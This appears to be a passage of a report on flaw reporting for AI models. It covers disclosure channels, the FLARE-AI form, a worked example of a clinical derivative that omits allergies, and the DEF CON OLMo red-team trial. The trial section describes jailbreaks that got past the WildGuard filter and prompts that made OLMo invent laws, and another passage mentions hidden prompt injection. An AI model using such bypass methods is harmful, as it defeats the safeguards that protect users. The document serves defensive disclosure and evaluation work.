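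Developers should provide a private contact next to the template. On GitHub, they can put it in a SECURITY.md file. The contact should accept reports of dangerous model behaviour as well as conventional security bugs, and people without a GitHub account should be able to use it.

The repository should give response times for both public and private reports. Piao and colleagues found such commitments in 65% of the policies that mention AI flaws, compared with 31% of those that don't. Meta's bounty programme confirms receipt of a report but says only that a further reply may take some time. Stanford CRFM's example of a good policy includes a promise to respond within 48 hours at first contact. A volunteer who maintains a model alone may only be able to promise a monthly check, but reporters would still know how long to wait before trying the hosting platform.

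Finally, the repository needs a log of changes. Stanford CRFM credits Meta with keeping one, although users have to piece it together from several repositories and documents. A better log would have an entry for each confirmed flaw, with the affected versions, the date, and what the developer changed or why it changed nothing. It should also include privately reported flaws, without the dangerous details. A hospital could then look up the version it runs and see whether anyone else has found that it leaves allergies out of summaries.

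## What a report must say and who should receive it

After choosing a channel, the hospital's staff still have to decide how much to write about the missing allergies and who else needs to know. Existing forms give little consistent guidance. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems before designing FLARE-AI, an open-source form that produces one report for many recipients.

### Twelve systems and 49 experts

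Four of the 12 systems belong to AI developers, two of them to OpenAI and one each to Google and Anthropic. Three belong to security organisations, namely the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the nonprofit MITRE, and CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Three are public databases of AI failures. The last two are Mozilla's 0din bounty programme and an OECD proposal that isn't yet a public form. The team recorded which problems each system accepts, what information it collects and what happens to a report afterwards.

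| System | Required fields | Total fields | Accepts anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (security bounty) | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The totals range from 7 to 53 fields, and some vary because certain answers lead to more questions. Only the three existing systems marked "yes" accept anonymous reports. Anonymity protects people who fear retaliation, but it can prevent the recipient from asking them follow-up questions. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends forms that let anonymous reporters stay in touch while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw. An ordinary email address doesn't support this.

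Longpre and colleagues found five recurring problems. Many AI researchers didn't know the forms existed, or couldn't tell what would happen to a report. Forms often didn't make clear which problems they covered, and organisations sorted harms into incompatible categories. Forms for similar problems collected very different information. Recipients rarely passed reports on, so someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a form for each company. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence.

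Some of the missing information would be easy to collect. Recipients told the team that they deal with a flaw more urgently if it is already public or soon will be, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms had a question about this. Most forms had a field for the model's name but none for its version.

Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academic researchers and nine people at AI developers. The experts saw early versions of FLARE-AI and suggested fields to add, remove or make compulsory. Security researchers tried it by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. Reporters generally wanted a short form, while recipients wanted more detail.

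Several of the resulting changes would help in any reporting template. The team added an "unknown" option because people who couldn't identify a model had been forced to pick one. It changed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original wording sounded as if the reporter was admitting wrongdoing. It also split severity into harm to an individual and harm to society. Flattery like GPT-4o's, for example, can look minor in one conversation but do serious damage across millions of them.

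The research is weaker on open-weight models. None of the 12 systems belongs to Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, and the experts came mainly from North America and Europe, although Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. The developers in the consultation asked for reports to name the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. These details are enough to find a fault in a hosted model, but downloaded copies of a model can differ in many more ways.

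### From three questions to a file

FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic? The first two answers determine which of four types the report falls under.

| | Someone with bad intent could use it | No malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has happened** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
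| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The reporter then fills in six core fields: who is reporting, which system is at fault, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the date. Longpre and colleagues are inconsistent about the first, because they also describe contact details as optional. Reporters who want to give more detail can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence, the people affected, and plans for publication. Questions about attackers appear only if the reporter says that malicious use is possible.

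FLARE-AI creates a file from these answers in a format called JSON-LD. Each piece of information has a standard label, so a recipient's software can copy details such as the model's name or the type of harm into its own records. The labels can also link to other information, such as the developer's page for that model. Longpre and colleagues designed conversions for several existing systems, including CERT/CC's and the AI Vulnerability Database's. A volunteer who maintains one model will have little use for this automation, but can still read the description and try the steps.

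In the last step, the reporter downloads the file and chooses who should get it. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw, and the reporter can change the selection or send the file themselves. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default. When it launched on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take part, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). For other recipients, the reporter gets a finished report and a list of places to send it.

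### Reports involving child sexual abuse material

If the reporter answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, the form stops the normal submission and directs them to the appropriate authorities. In the United States this is usually the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Sending an image or a detailed prompt to a developer or a public database could spread illegal material. For the same reason, the reporter should not try to reproduce the output, although reporters are advised to do so for almost every other flaw.

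Child-safety organisations pointed out in the consultation that reporters might file such a case under harm to children or human rights violations instead of sexual content, so the team made the guidance appear for all three categories. Some of these experts also proposed a separate, sanitised report that would identify the model as having produced such material but include no prompts or images. The published design blocks the report instead. That protects the reporter, but the developer may never learn which model produced the material unless the authorities pass this on. The sanitised version seems worth adding, particularly for open-weight models, because a hosting platform could use it to find and remove a derivative made for this purpose.

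### A report about a compressed derivative

Suppose a small software company fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on clinical notes and published the result as WardNotes-8B. A volunteer then compressed it to 4 bits per weight, rounding each weight to one of 16 values, which cut the file to about a quarter of its size. The hospital downloaded the volunteer's file and runs it with Ollama. A nurse notices that a summary has left out a penicillin allergy and corrects it before anyone prescribes the drug.

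The answer to all three opening questions is no, so this is a hazard. With only the six core fields, someone could submit "WardNotes leaves out allergies", but nobody could do much with that. In the invented report below, the staff add the details a recipient needs to reproduce the fault.

| Detail | What the hospital writes | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact file | WardNotes-8B, 4-bit version, with the file's hash and download date | Another compressed copy may behave differently |
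| Ancestry | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned by the company, compressed by the volunteer | Any of the three could have introduced the fault |
| Software | Ollama, with its version number | Other software may give different answers |
| Settings | Most likely word chosen every time; limit of 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) | Long notes may be cut off before the model reads the allergies |
| System prompt | "Summarise these notes in under 100 words" | The word limit may push allergies out |
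| Guard model | On, with its name and policy | It may have blocked part of the summary |
| Test | 200 invented patients, each with one allergy; 52 summaries left it out | The recipient can repeat the same test |
| Expected result | Every recorded allergy appears | The developer may not know that omissions are dangerous here |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. It identifies a file more reliably than a name, which an uploader can reuse for a new version. The staff should also list any adapter, a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that an adapter can do this without changing the main weights, so the hash of the main file would still match.

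A report also needs to name the 4-bit format, because formats can differ in how they affect a model's safety. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with compressed copies. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, while a 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like attacks. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a harmful answer, and a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B carried on in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. Another common 4-bit format changed neither model's behaviour. A developer that tested a copy in a different format from the one in the report could therefore miss a real fault.

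The software that runs the model can make a similar difference. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical weights with the same settings in six programs. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84% of a set of school maths problems in the reference program and 74% in Ollama. For a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. Reporters can include these details in FLARE-AI's steps to reproduce, but the categories of information that Longpre and colleagues compared don't list the compression format, the file's hash or the program running the model separately. A template for open-weight models should have a field for each.

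The guard model could be the reason an allergy is missing. If the hospital's software summarises the notes one section at a time, a guard model that blocks discussion of illegal drugs might remove the section about an allergy to morphine. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) makes the general point that when something outside the model rejects a request, that isn't direct evidence of what the model can do.

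### Finding where the fault began

Someone first has to check whether the fault comes from the model or from the hospital's own setup. They repeat the test with the guard model off, no word limit in the system prompt and enough room for the longest notes. If the number of faulty summaries falls from 52 to 34, the hospital can fix the 18 that disappeared by changing its setup. It should still mention them in its report, since other users may have copied the same settings.

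The next step is to run the same 200 cases through four versions of the model, using the same software and settings for each.

| Version | Summaries that leave out the allergy |
|---|---|
| Original Llama | 4 of 200 |
| Original Llama, compressed | 6 of 200 |
| WardNotes | 31 of 200 |
| WardNotes, compressed (the hospital's file) | 34 of 200 |

Fine-tuning adds 27 faulty summaries in the full-size models and 28 in the compressed ones, while compression adds only two or three. So most of the faulty summaries come from the software company's fine-tuning, perhaps because its training examples also left out allergies. Testing another model that the company trained on the same notes would help confirm this.

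If the original Llama had also failed about 30 times, Meta would be the most important recipient of the report, and other derivatives of Llama would probably need testing. If only the two compressed versions had failed, the compression method would be the likely cause. If only the hospital's file had failed, the cause might be the combination of fine-tuning and compression, or a mistake the volunteer made with that file.

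A comparison based on one patient would be much less reliable. Kaya also tested 8-bit copies, which are much closer to the originals. Their overall rate of harmful answers hardly changed, but the verdict on individual prompts changed in 3% to 10% of cases. A single summary that is correct in Llama and wrong in WardNotes could therefore be due to chance, and even the two or three extra failures after compression are too few to show that compression caused them.

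A derivative's flaws may not come from its parent. Of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues traced, 3,765 named a parent, but only 57 of these had a parent that was also flagged. The proportion may be quite different for dangerous answers, which the flags mostly didn't cover. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer evaluates one specific version, and that derivatives of a model that passed might still fail. The hospital would therefore learn little about WardNotes from a clean result for Llama.

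The hospital's staff don't have to do all this before reporting. If they identify the exact file and include their invented cases, the software company can run the comparison and look at its own training data. A reporter with time for only one check should try the original model with the same prompt and settings, because the result will show which developer to contact first.

### Who can act on the report

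| Recipient | Why it needs the report |
|---|---|
| The software company | Its fine-tuning caused most of the failures |
| The volunteer | People download the faulty file from the volunteer's page |
| Meta | The original sometimes fails too, and others may fine-tune it in the same way |
| Hugging Face | It hosts both files and may be able to reach an uploader who doesn't answer |
| A public incident database | Hospitals using other models can learn to check for the same fault |

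FLARE-AI would handle only part of this. It selects recipients based partly on the model the reporter names, so a report naming Llama would go to Meta, even though the software company has more to fix. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to handle flaws that spread through fine-tuning. For now, the reporter has to look up who made each derivative on its download page and contact them separately.

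CERT/CC isn't on the list because nobody is attacking the model. It would belong there if a patient could hide an instruction in an online form that made the model leave out whatever the instruction named. That would be a vulnerability, and it might affect many products that summarise documents. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, when FLARE-AI sends such a report to CERT/CC, specialists review it, look for the same weakness in other companies' products and, if necessary, arrange disclosure with everyone affected. They can also publish a notice and add the flaw to the CVE catalogue. A person who found the problem in one hospital could hardly do all this alone.

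Some evaluators define a security vulnerability more narrowly. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves the term for problems that attackers could soon exploit and that have a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce tells developers about these before publishing, and puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. The condition about a fix is hard to apply to open-weight models, since no fix reaches every copy. A reporter should therefore describe who could exploit the flaw and what each recipient could change, and not rely on the label alone.

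Sending a report to more people has drawbacks. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, on the difficulty of managing a flood of reports when many may not be serious. Security researchers in FLARE-AI's consultation also expected near-duplicates, because someone can change a few words in a prompt and submit it again. If one click sends a weak report to ten organisations, ten teams have to read it. More recipients also create more chances for a dangerous method to leak. The design addresses this by giving databases only the public information and developers the full technical details.

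Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster sorting or faster repairs. The trials with security researchers found confusing terms and missing options, but they couldn't show what happens when thousands of people use the form or when a developer ignores the reports it receives. FLARE-AI saves effort for someone who would otherwise fill in a dozen forms, which its creators estimate could take a day or more. A hospital reporting one fault in one derivative model would save much less effort and would benefit mainly from the form's questions.

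### What public incident databases add

An incident database collects cases from many developers, while a developer's issue tracker covers only that developer's models. If three hospitals using models from three developers report that summaries left out patients' allergies, each developer sees one complaint, but a database can show that summarising medical notes is risky whichever model does it. The database's record also remains available if a small company closes or deletes its model's page.

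The databases collect different things. The AI Incident Database covers harms and near misses, including AI errors and deliberate misuse, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *What experts can learn tracking AI harms* (2026). It draws heavily on news coverage, so it will probably miss a fault that a nurse caught in time unless the hospital submits it. The AI Vulnerability Database also accepts flaws that haven't harmed anyone, and sorts them by whether they concern security, ethics or performance. None of these databases can show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many times the models worked correctly.

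New databases may add to the overlap that Longpre and colleagues found. *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* (Antipov, 2026) describes a global platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses, which the Linux Foundation presented in August 2026. Three members of the US House of Representatives introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) on 18 June. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), NIST would set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one, and reporting would be voluntary.

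The bill defines a flaw in almost the same words as FLARE-AI. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, so the similarity isn't independent support for the definition. A shared definition would still make it easier to move reports between the two systems. The bill would also require NIST to consider whether software can read the database's records and whether they work with existing systems, so that the hospital could describe its missing allergies once and the national database could use the same file.

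## Judging reports in the OLMo trial

When a developer receives a report like the hospital's, someone has to decide whether it shows a real fault in the model and what to change. In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, tested a way of doing this in public. It invited people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, to report flaws in its open model OLMo, which ran with Ai2's guard model, WildGuard. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). The paper is largely the judges' account, but two prizewinners have also described the event.

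### A model card written to be disproved

AI Village, which hosted the trial, had held a larger contest in 2023, where more than 2,000 people tried to break leading models, including GPT-4 (Goldman, 2024, *World’s biggest hacker fest spotlights AI’s soaring importance*). They only had to find single examples of bad behaviour. In 2024 the organisers wanted reports that a developer could act on, so they used one model and had representatives of its developer attend. The judging panel came from Ai2 and UL Research Institutes, a safety-testing organisation that had agreed to test current and future versions of OLMo. They had three months to prepare.

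The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". Under this definition, nobody can show that a model has a flaw until its developer has stated what the model is for. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024), in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, point out that most cards give test scores without stating the model's purpose. For example, a company can't tell from WildGuard's scores whether the model can replace human moderators of English-language social media in South Africa. If the company tries this and WildGuard performs badly, Ai2 has made no claim that the failure contradicts. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues found only about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk in nearly 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face, so reporters often have little to compare a model's behaviour with.

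For the trial, Ai2 and UL Research Institutes wrote a new card that combined test scores with statements of intent. They claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that WildGuard would block harmful ones. They deliberately claimed more than any model could achieve and left out many details, so that participants would have plenty to disprove.

A weakness of judging a model against its documentation is that a developer can reduce the number of flaws by promising less. Suppose the company behind WardNotes claims on its card that the model produces complete summaries of clinical notes. The missing allergies violate that claim. If the company instead writes that summaries "may omit important information", the same behaviour matches the card, but patients are in just as much danger. The definition of a flaw behind FLARE-AI helps because it covers implied policies as well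 as stated ones, and anyone who offers a model for summarising clinical notes implies that it will include allergies.

### How the panel sorted the reports

The organisers expected to receive more reports than they could handle, so they published a simple grading scheme in AI Village's *Rubric*.

| Category | What the panel asked | Best grade |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Does the behaviour violate the model card? | Violation, meaning the card or the model should change |
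| Consistency | Do published tests already cover this behaviour? | Unknown, meaning they don't |
| Evidence | Did the reporter collect enough data in a sound way? | Adequate and sound |

The consistency category determined how much evidence a report needed. HarmBench, a published set of harmful requests, had already shown that OLMo was unlikely to help write malware. A participant who argued the opposite needed evidence that outweighed that result, so the panel would examine their data more closely. It was easier to establish a flaw involving a type of cybercrime that HarmBench left out. McGregor and colleagues later defined the categories differently, using "significance" for whether a problem is important and "consistency" for whether it violates the documentation. A permanent programme would need to choose one set of definitions.

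To assess the evidence in a report, the panel wanted to know where the examples came from, how the reporter had altered them and how many there were. AI Village gave the example of HarmBench's copyright test, which inserts song titles into a sentence asking for the lyrics. A participant could extend the test to 1,000 popular songs, or check whether a model that refuses a direct request will continue a song from its opening verses.

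The panel reviewed a report in full only if it passed quicker checks. It sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw wasn't significant. Usually the reporter had found another example of a known type of failure without showing a pattern. The panel used standard replies for reports it sent back at this stage and wrote more specific ones for reports that got further. Participants could appeal to the event's organisers.

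Suppose a first check takes five minutes, a full review takes an hour, and a quarter of the reports pass the first check. Reviewing 200 reports then takes about 67 hours, compared with 200 hours if every report gets a full review. But a quick check may reject a report of a serious flaw because the reporter described it badly. At DEF CON, volunteers helped participants improve reports that the panel had returned, but someone who gets a standard reply from an online repository may give up.

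The panel also had to work out which part of the system had failed. While processing reports, it discovered that WildGuard was more permissive than expected. When the software detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, rather than blocking it, so OLMo could still answer. Participants couldn't see this setting, although many of their reports depended on it.

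Those reports therefore apply to one way of combining OLMo and WildGuard. The same problem may not occur if an operator sets WildGuard to block requests outright, and anyone who downloads OLMo alone has no filter. A model card should give results with and without the guard model, because Casper and colleagues rightly assume that some operators will turn these filters off.

### The $50 and $500 awards

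At first the panel paid only for reports that justified a change to the model card. Most participants were used to ordinary security contests, in which one working attack is enough, and sent single prompts that got past the safeguards. After half a day of judging, the organisers announced new rules in AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. They raised the main award tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 award for a single prompt that produced a violation.

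The panel then went back over all the earlier reports and paid more than 20 of the smaller awards, mostly for jailbreaks. But a participant could now produce many similar jailbreaks and claim $50 for each, and twenty of them would have earned as much as two thorough reports. For the second day, the organisers stopped giving the $50 award for jailbreaks, though a participant could still earn $500 by showing that a type of jailbreak worked across many requests.

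In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley describes taking part as someone fairly new to language models. He had to ask the panel what a model card was. He won several $50 awards on the first day. McGregor and colleagues, who call him "the security engineer", report that he was frustrated when jailbreaks stopped qualifying. He then learned to run larger tests and finished with two $500 awards, seven $50 awards and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. His total of $2,350 was almost a third of the money paid out.

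McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have kept going without both the early payments and the stricter rule that followed. They recommend paying mainly for systematic violations and giving limited recognition for single examples. That seems sensible, but a permanent programme should set the limits in advance, because people who have done the work will resent a change in the rules.

### One failure and a pattern of failures

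The panel wanted more than one example because a language model's answers vary, and even a good model fails sometimes. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, one claim on OLMo's card was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, so it could fail on up to 5% of them and still meet the claim.

Suppose a tester picks 100 such questions at random and asks each one once. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the tester should expect about five failures. The probability of seeing at least one is:

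1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

A single failure is therefore almost certain even if the claim is true, so it provides no evidence against the claim. To find out how many failures would be surprising, the tester can use the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of *k* or more failures:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(100, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(100 − i), adding the terms from i = k to i = 100

Here C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 100 questions fail.

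| Failures in 100 questions | Probability if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.994 |
| 5 or more | 0.564 |
| 8 or more | 0.128 |
| 10 or more | 0.028 |
| 12 or more | 0.004 |

A model that met the claim would produce 12 or more failures in at most about one test in 230, a probability of 0.004. A tester who sees 12 failures therefore has strong evidence that the true failure rate is above 5%. The 0.004 is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what other tests have found.

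A panel that receives many reports has to be more careful. If 200 people each ran this test on a model with a true failure rate of exactly 5%, the chance that at least one of them would get 12 or more failures by luck is about 58%. The panel can address this by rerunning the test with new questions, since the same result is unlikely to happen twice by luck.

Repeating the same question is less useful than asking new ones. For his first $500 report, Farley initially ran 20 prompts 25 times each, for 500 answers. Suppose that in a test like this, two prompts fail every time and the other 18 never fail. Then 50 of the 500 answers, or 10%, are failures. If the answers were independent, the probability of this many failures at a true rate of 5% would be less than one in 10,000. But the tester has found only two bad prompts out of 20, and if 5% of all prompts were bad, a sample of 20 would include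 at least two about 26% of the time. Repeated runs show how reliably a prompt fails, but the tester needs different prompts to learn how widespread the problem is. Farley's reviewers asked him for more prompts, and he concluded that a solid case needed at least 100.

### Prompts chosen because they fail

These calculations all assume that the tester chose the questions without knowing how the model would answer. But people looking for flaws usually try one prompt after another and keep those that make the model fail. Suppose someone tries 240 prompts and gets 12 failures, the 5% that the card allows. If they submit those 12 along with 88 of the prompts the model handled correctly, the panel sees a failure rate of 12%.

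At DEF CON the software recorded every prompt and answer, so the panel could check for this kind of selection. Spot checks found several reports in which the participant's argument didn't match the data. A developer has no such record when someone tests an open-weight model on their own computer, but it can ask reporters to separate exploring from testing. The reporter first uses any prompts they like to find a suspected weakness, then writes down a rule for producing new prompts and counts every result from those. The hospital's test of 200 invented patients would meet this standard if the staff created all the patients before running the model. The developer can then use the same rule to create 200 more.

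Even a sound test may not contradict the card if it uses a different type of prompt. Farley showed that one way of altering harmful requests made OLMo refuse them less often. In response, Ai2 added to the card that such changes could reduce the refusal rate for malicious requests from about 90% to between 66% and 72%. The original figure could still be right for unaltered requests, but readers needed to know that it didn't hold for altered ones.

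Requiring reports to show a pattern also makes more sense for accidents than for attacks. A company deploying a chatbot needs to know how often it will insult someone. But an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one prompt that works, and nobody can stop them from trying thousands on a downloaded model. A developer should therefore take a single example seriously if it is dangerous enough to belong in a private report. Reviewers can investigate how general the problem is once they have started dealing with it.

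### The report on legal advice

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, won the prize for the best single report. He first earned a bounty for a jailbreak that switched between languages. On the second day the organisers required reports to be in English, because the panel had trouble grading answers in Japanese and Korean. After talking to one of the organisers, he realised that his real target was the model card.

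The card contained no warning about legal advice, and Ai2's claim to support all common uses could be read as including it. Shea-Blymyer, who remembered a lawyer getting into trouble after using ChatGPT for legal research, first tried to get OLMo to agree with common misconceptions about the law. This worked well, but he had to read each answer closely to decide whether it was wrong.

He then asked for help with laws that didn't exist. In one prompt, he posed as a lawyer representing food trucks and asked for a summary of Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill". OLMo supplied a bill number and described what the bill would do. Any summary of a nonexistent bill had to be false, so a reviewer could recognise the failure without legal training. This made the report much easier to judge than one about real laws.

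Shea-Blymyer submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The panel told him he was close to a $500 award but needed 20 different prompts, so he wrote 12 more about other invented legal documents. Ai2 then warned on the card that the model might give professional advice by accident and was not a substitute for a qualified professional.

The evidence justified that warning. The test showed that OLMo would invent details when a question contained a false assumption, but it didn't measure how often OLMo would be wrong about real laws. Other Ai2 documentation, which the participants hadn't received, already ruled out legal advice, so the report revealed a mismatch between two of Ai2's documents as well as a fault in the model.

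McGregor and colleagues connect the change to two incidents in which court filings included cases that chatbots had invented. They argue that the new warning makes such harm substantially less likely among responsible users, but they didn't measure its effect. A lawyer who uses an application built on OLMo may never see the model card, and the model still answers as it did before.

### Listing forbidden uses or supported ones

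By adding the warning, Ai2 put legal advice on a list of uses to avoid. Under this approach, which McGregor and colleagues call "denylisting", the developer allows any use unless someone has shown it to be unsafe, so the list is always incomplete. For example, users can't tell from a warning about legal advice whether the model can plan a scuba dive, one of the tests the organisers suggested.

The alternative is "allowlisting", in which the developer names the uses it supports and treats all others as unsupported. This is closer to how safety engineers work, since they collect evidence that a system is safe for a particular purpose in a particular setting. It also makes reports easier to judge, because the developer has made a specific claim to check them against. But people will use a general-purpose model for many things the developer hasn't listed. If the developer dismisses every report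 about those uses, it will miss much of the harm.

McGregor and colleagues think the best solution is probably a combination. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* proposes extending both lists until they cover most of a model's likely uses, prioritising common uses and those where harm is likely or severe. For WardNotes, the company could support drafting summaries of English ward notes for a clinician to check, and rule out using the summaries to decide what to prescribe. It should also list important uses that it hasn't tested, such as summarising children's notes. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the company considers an unlisted use safe or dangerous, or hasn't tested it.

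The two lists help a careful hospital decide what to do with an open-weight model. They also give hospital staff a clear basis for a report if the model fails at something its developer said it could do. Neither list prevents anyone from using the model as they please.

### Reviewers' time and knowledge

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of the 200 reports to a small scientific peer review. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that the judges worked nonstop all weekend. Software could run prompts many times, but people still had to decide which answers were harmful. That decision can depend on context, because the same information can be useful to one person and dangerous if another has it, and a picture of a religious figure may be illegal in one country and celebrated in another.

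Some reports also required specialist knowledge. The panel had to find out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance, and it consulted legal experts at the event. The panel probably coped partly because the participants had similar backgrounds and sent similar reports. Most participants tried to get past the filters, even though AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* had ranked this as harder than finding an unsafe use, repeating a past incident or testing for prejudice against a group that existing tests ignored, such as the Māori. Shea-Blymyer won by combining the two approaches the guide ranked as easiest. A public repository would receive more varied reports from nurses, teachers and lawyers, so its reviewers would need a wider range of expertise.

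Accepting only English reports made the panel's job manageable but excluded other languages, an important source of flaws. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested a later Ai2 model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, on harmful requests in 44 languages. The model gave harmful answers to 2.8% of the original English prompts and 10.7% of the translated versions. A developer that reads only English reports will probably underestimate how often its model fails, although this result doesn't show what the panel missed in 2024.

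McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation unable to judge reports about a particular use should forbid that use and train the model to refuse it. This could work for a hosted model, but people can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, and forbidding the use would give the developer a reason to ignore their reports. Finding outside experts would be better where the use is common. The company behind WardNotes, for example, could ask a hospital pharmacist to review reports about allergies.

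They also recommend giving reporters a way to label each answer as safe or unsafe, a template, and public examples of successful reports, all of which would save reviewers time. Their proposal to filter reports by the sender's record on a bounty platform is riskier. It would exclude some people who submit misleading data, but it could also exclude a nurse who is reporting a problem for the first time and has no record. Developers could use these records to decide which reports to read first, but shouldn't use them to reject any.

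### What a staffed weekend could not test

McGregor and colleagues concede that the trial would have failed if the panel hadn't been able to talk to participants as problems arose. Staff from what is now the UK AI Security Institute showed Farley how to run large tests. On the first evening he met one of the reviewers by chance and got advice on what the panel wanted. He later explained an unclear report in person and received $50 for it, but he lost a possible award because he ran out of time to count the results of another report. An online repository would have no deadline, but participants would lose most of this help.

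Everyone at DEF CON tested the same copy of OLMo on the same servers. A permanent repository for an open-weight model would get reports about compressed copies, derivatives and unfamiliar software, often without a full log. The event can't show how many reports to expect in an ordinary month, since the participants were hackers at a conference with prize money available. The panel also didn't have to deal with years of duplicates, decide whether an old report still applied to a new version, or warn people who had already downloaded the model.

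AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* reports that the findings from the organisers' first two events came in formats that developers would find hard to use at scale. The organisers had also assumed that the tests behind OLMo's card were accurate, but discovered that faulty tests could give false assurance. This undermines part of the grading scheme, which required stronger proof from anyone who disagreed with a published test. For their next event, planned for DEF CON in August 2025, they offered bounties for finding errors and gaps in the tests.

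### What happened in later OLMo releases

McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports. Ai2 announced Olmo 3.1 on 12 December 2025, sixteen months after the trial. The model card for *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* gives a single overall safety score of 89.5, compared with 84.2 for the earlier OLMo 2 32B. Ai2 had changed much else about the model in the meantime, so the improvement can't be credited to the trial.

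The card warns generally that the model can produce harmful content and that its statements are often inaccurate. It does not list supported or forbidden uses or warn specifically about legal advice, but it refers readers to Ai2's Responsible Use Guidelines, which McGregor and colleagues cite as the document that already ruled out legal advice in 2024. People can report errors in the card by email. The card has largely returned to the format that *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* criticised, with test scores but little about what the model is for.

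This doesn't mean Ai2 ignored the findings. Allyson Ettinger, who co-wrote the trial paper, is also a core contributor to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), so at least one member of the team knew about them. Ai2 may have used the reports in training or testing without mentioning it on the card. Ai2 also publishes its training data and many intermediate versions of its models, so outsiders could investigate when a fault first appeared.

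Ai2 could keep Shea-Blymyer's 20 prompts as a permanent test, add new ones that the model can't have seen in training, and publish the score with each release. Someone choosing between two versions of OLMo could then see whether the newer one still invents laws.

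## Correcting a model that cannot be recalled

Suppose the company behind WardNotes repeats the hospital's test, confirms that the model leaves out drug allergies, and trains a version that doesn't. OpenAI could undo GPT-4o's flattery for all its users in about a day. The WardNotes company can post the new version on its download page just as quickly, but the hospital's server will keep running the old file until someone at the hospital replaces it.

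### Seven responses to a confirmed flaw

| Response | Who must act | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed model card | The developer | People choosing a model | Most people who already have it |
| Public advisory | The developer, or whoever found the flaw | People who follow such notices | People who don't know which model they are using |
| Corrected version | The developer, makers of derivatives, then each operator | Operators who install it | Users of derivatives that nobody rebuilds |
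| Updated filter or guard model | The developer, then each operator | Operators who install it, whichever copy they run | Operators who use no filter |
| Removal of the download | The developer or the hosting platform | People who haven't downloaded the model yet | Everyone who has a copy |
| Direct notice | The developer | Users who left contact details | People who got the model elsewhere |
| Licence enforcement | Whoever owns the rights | Known companies that break the terms | Anonymous users, and anyone who keeps to the terms |

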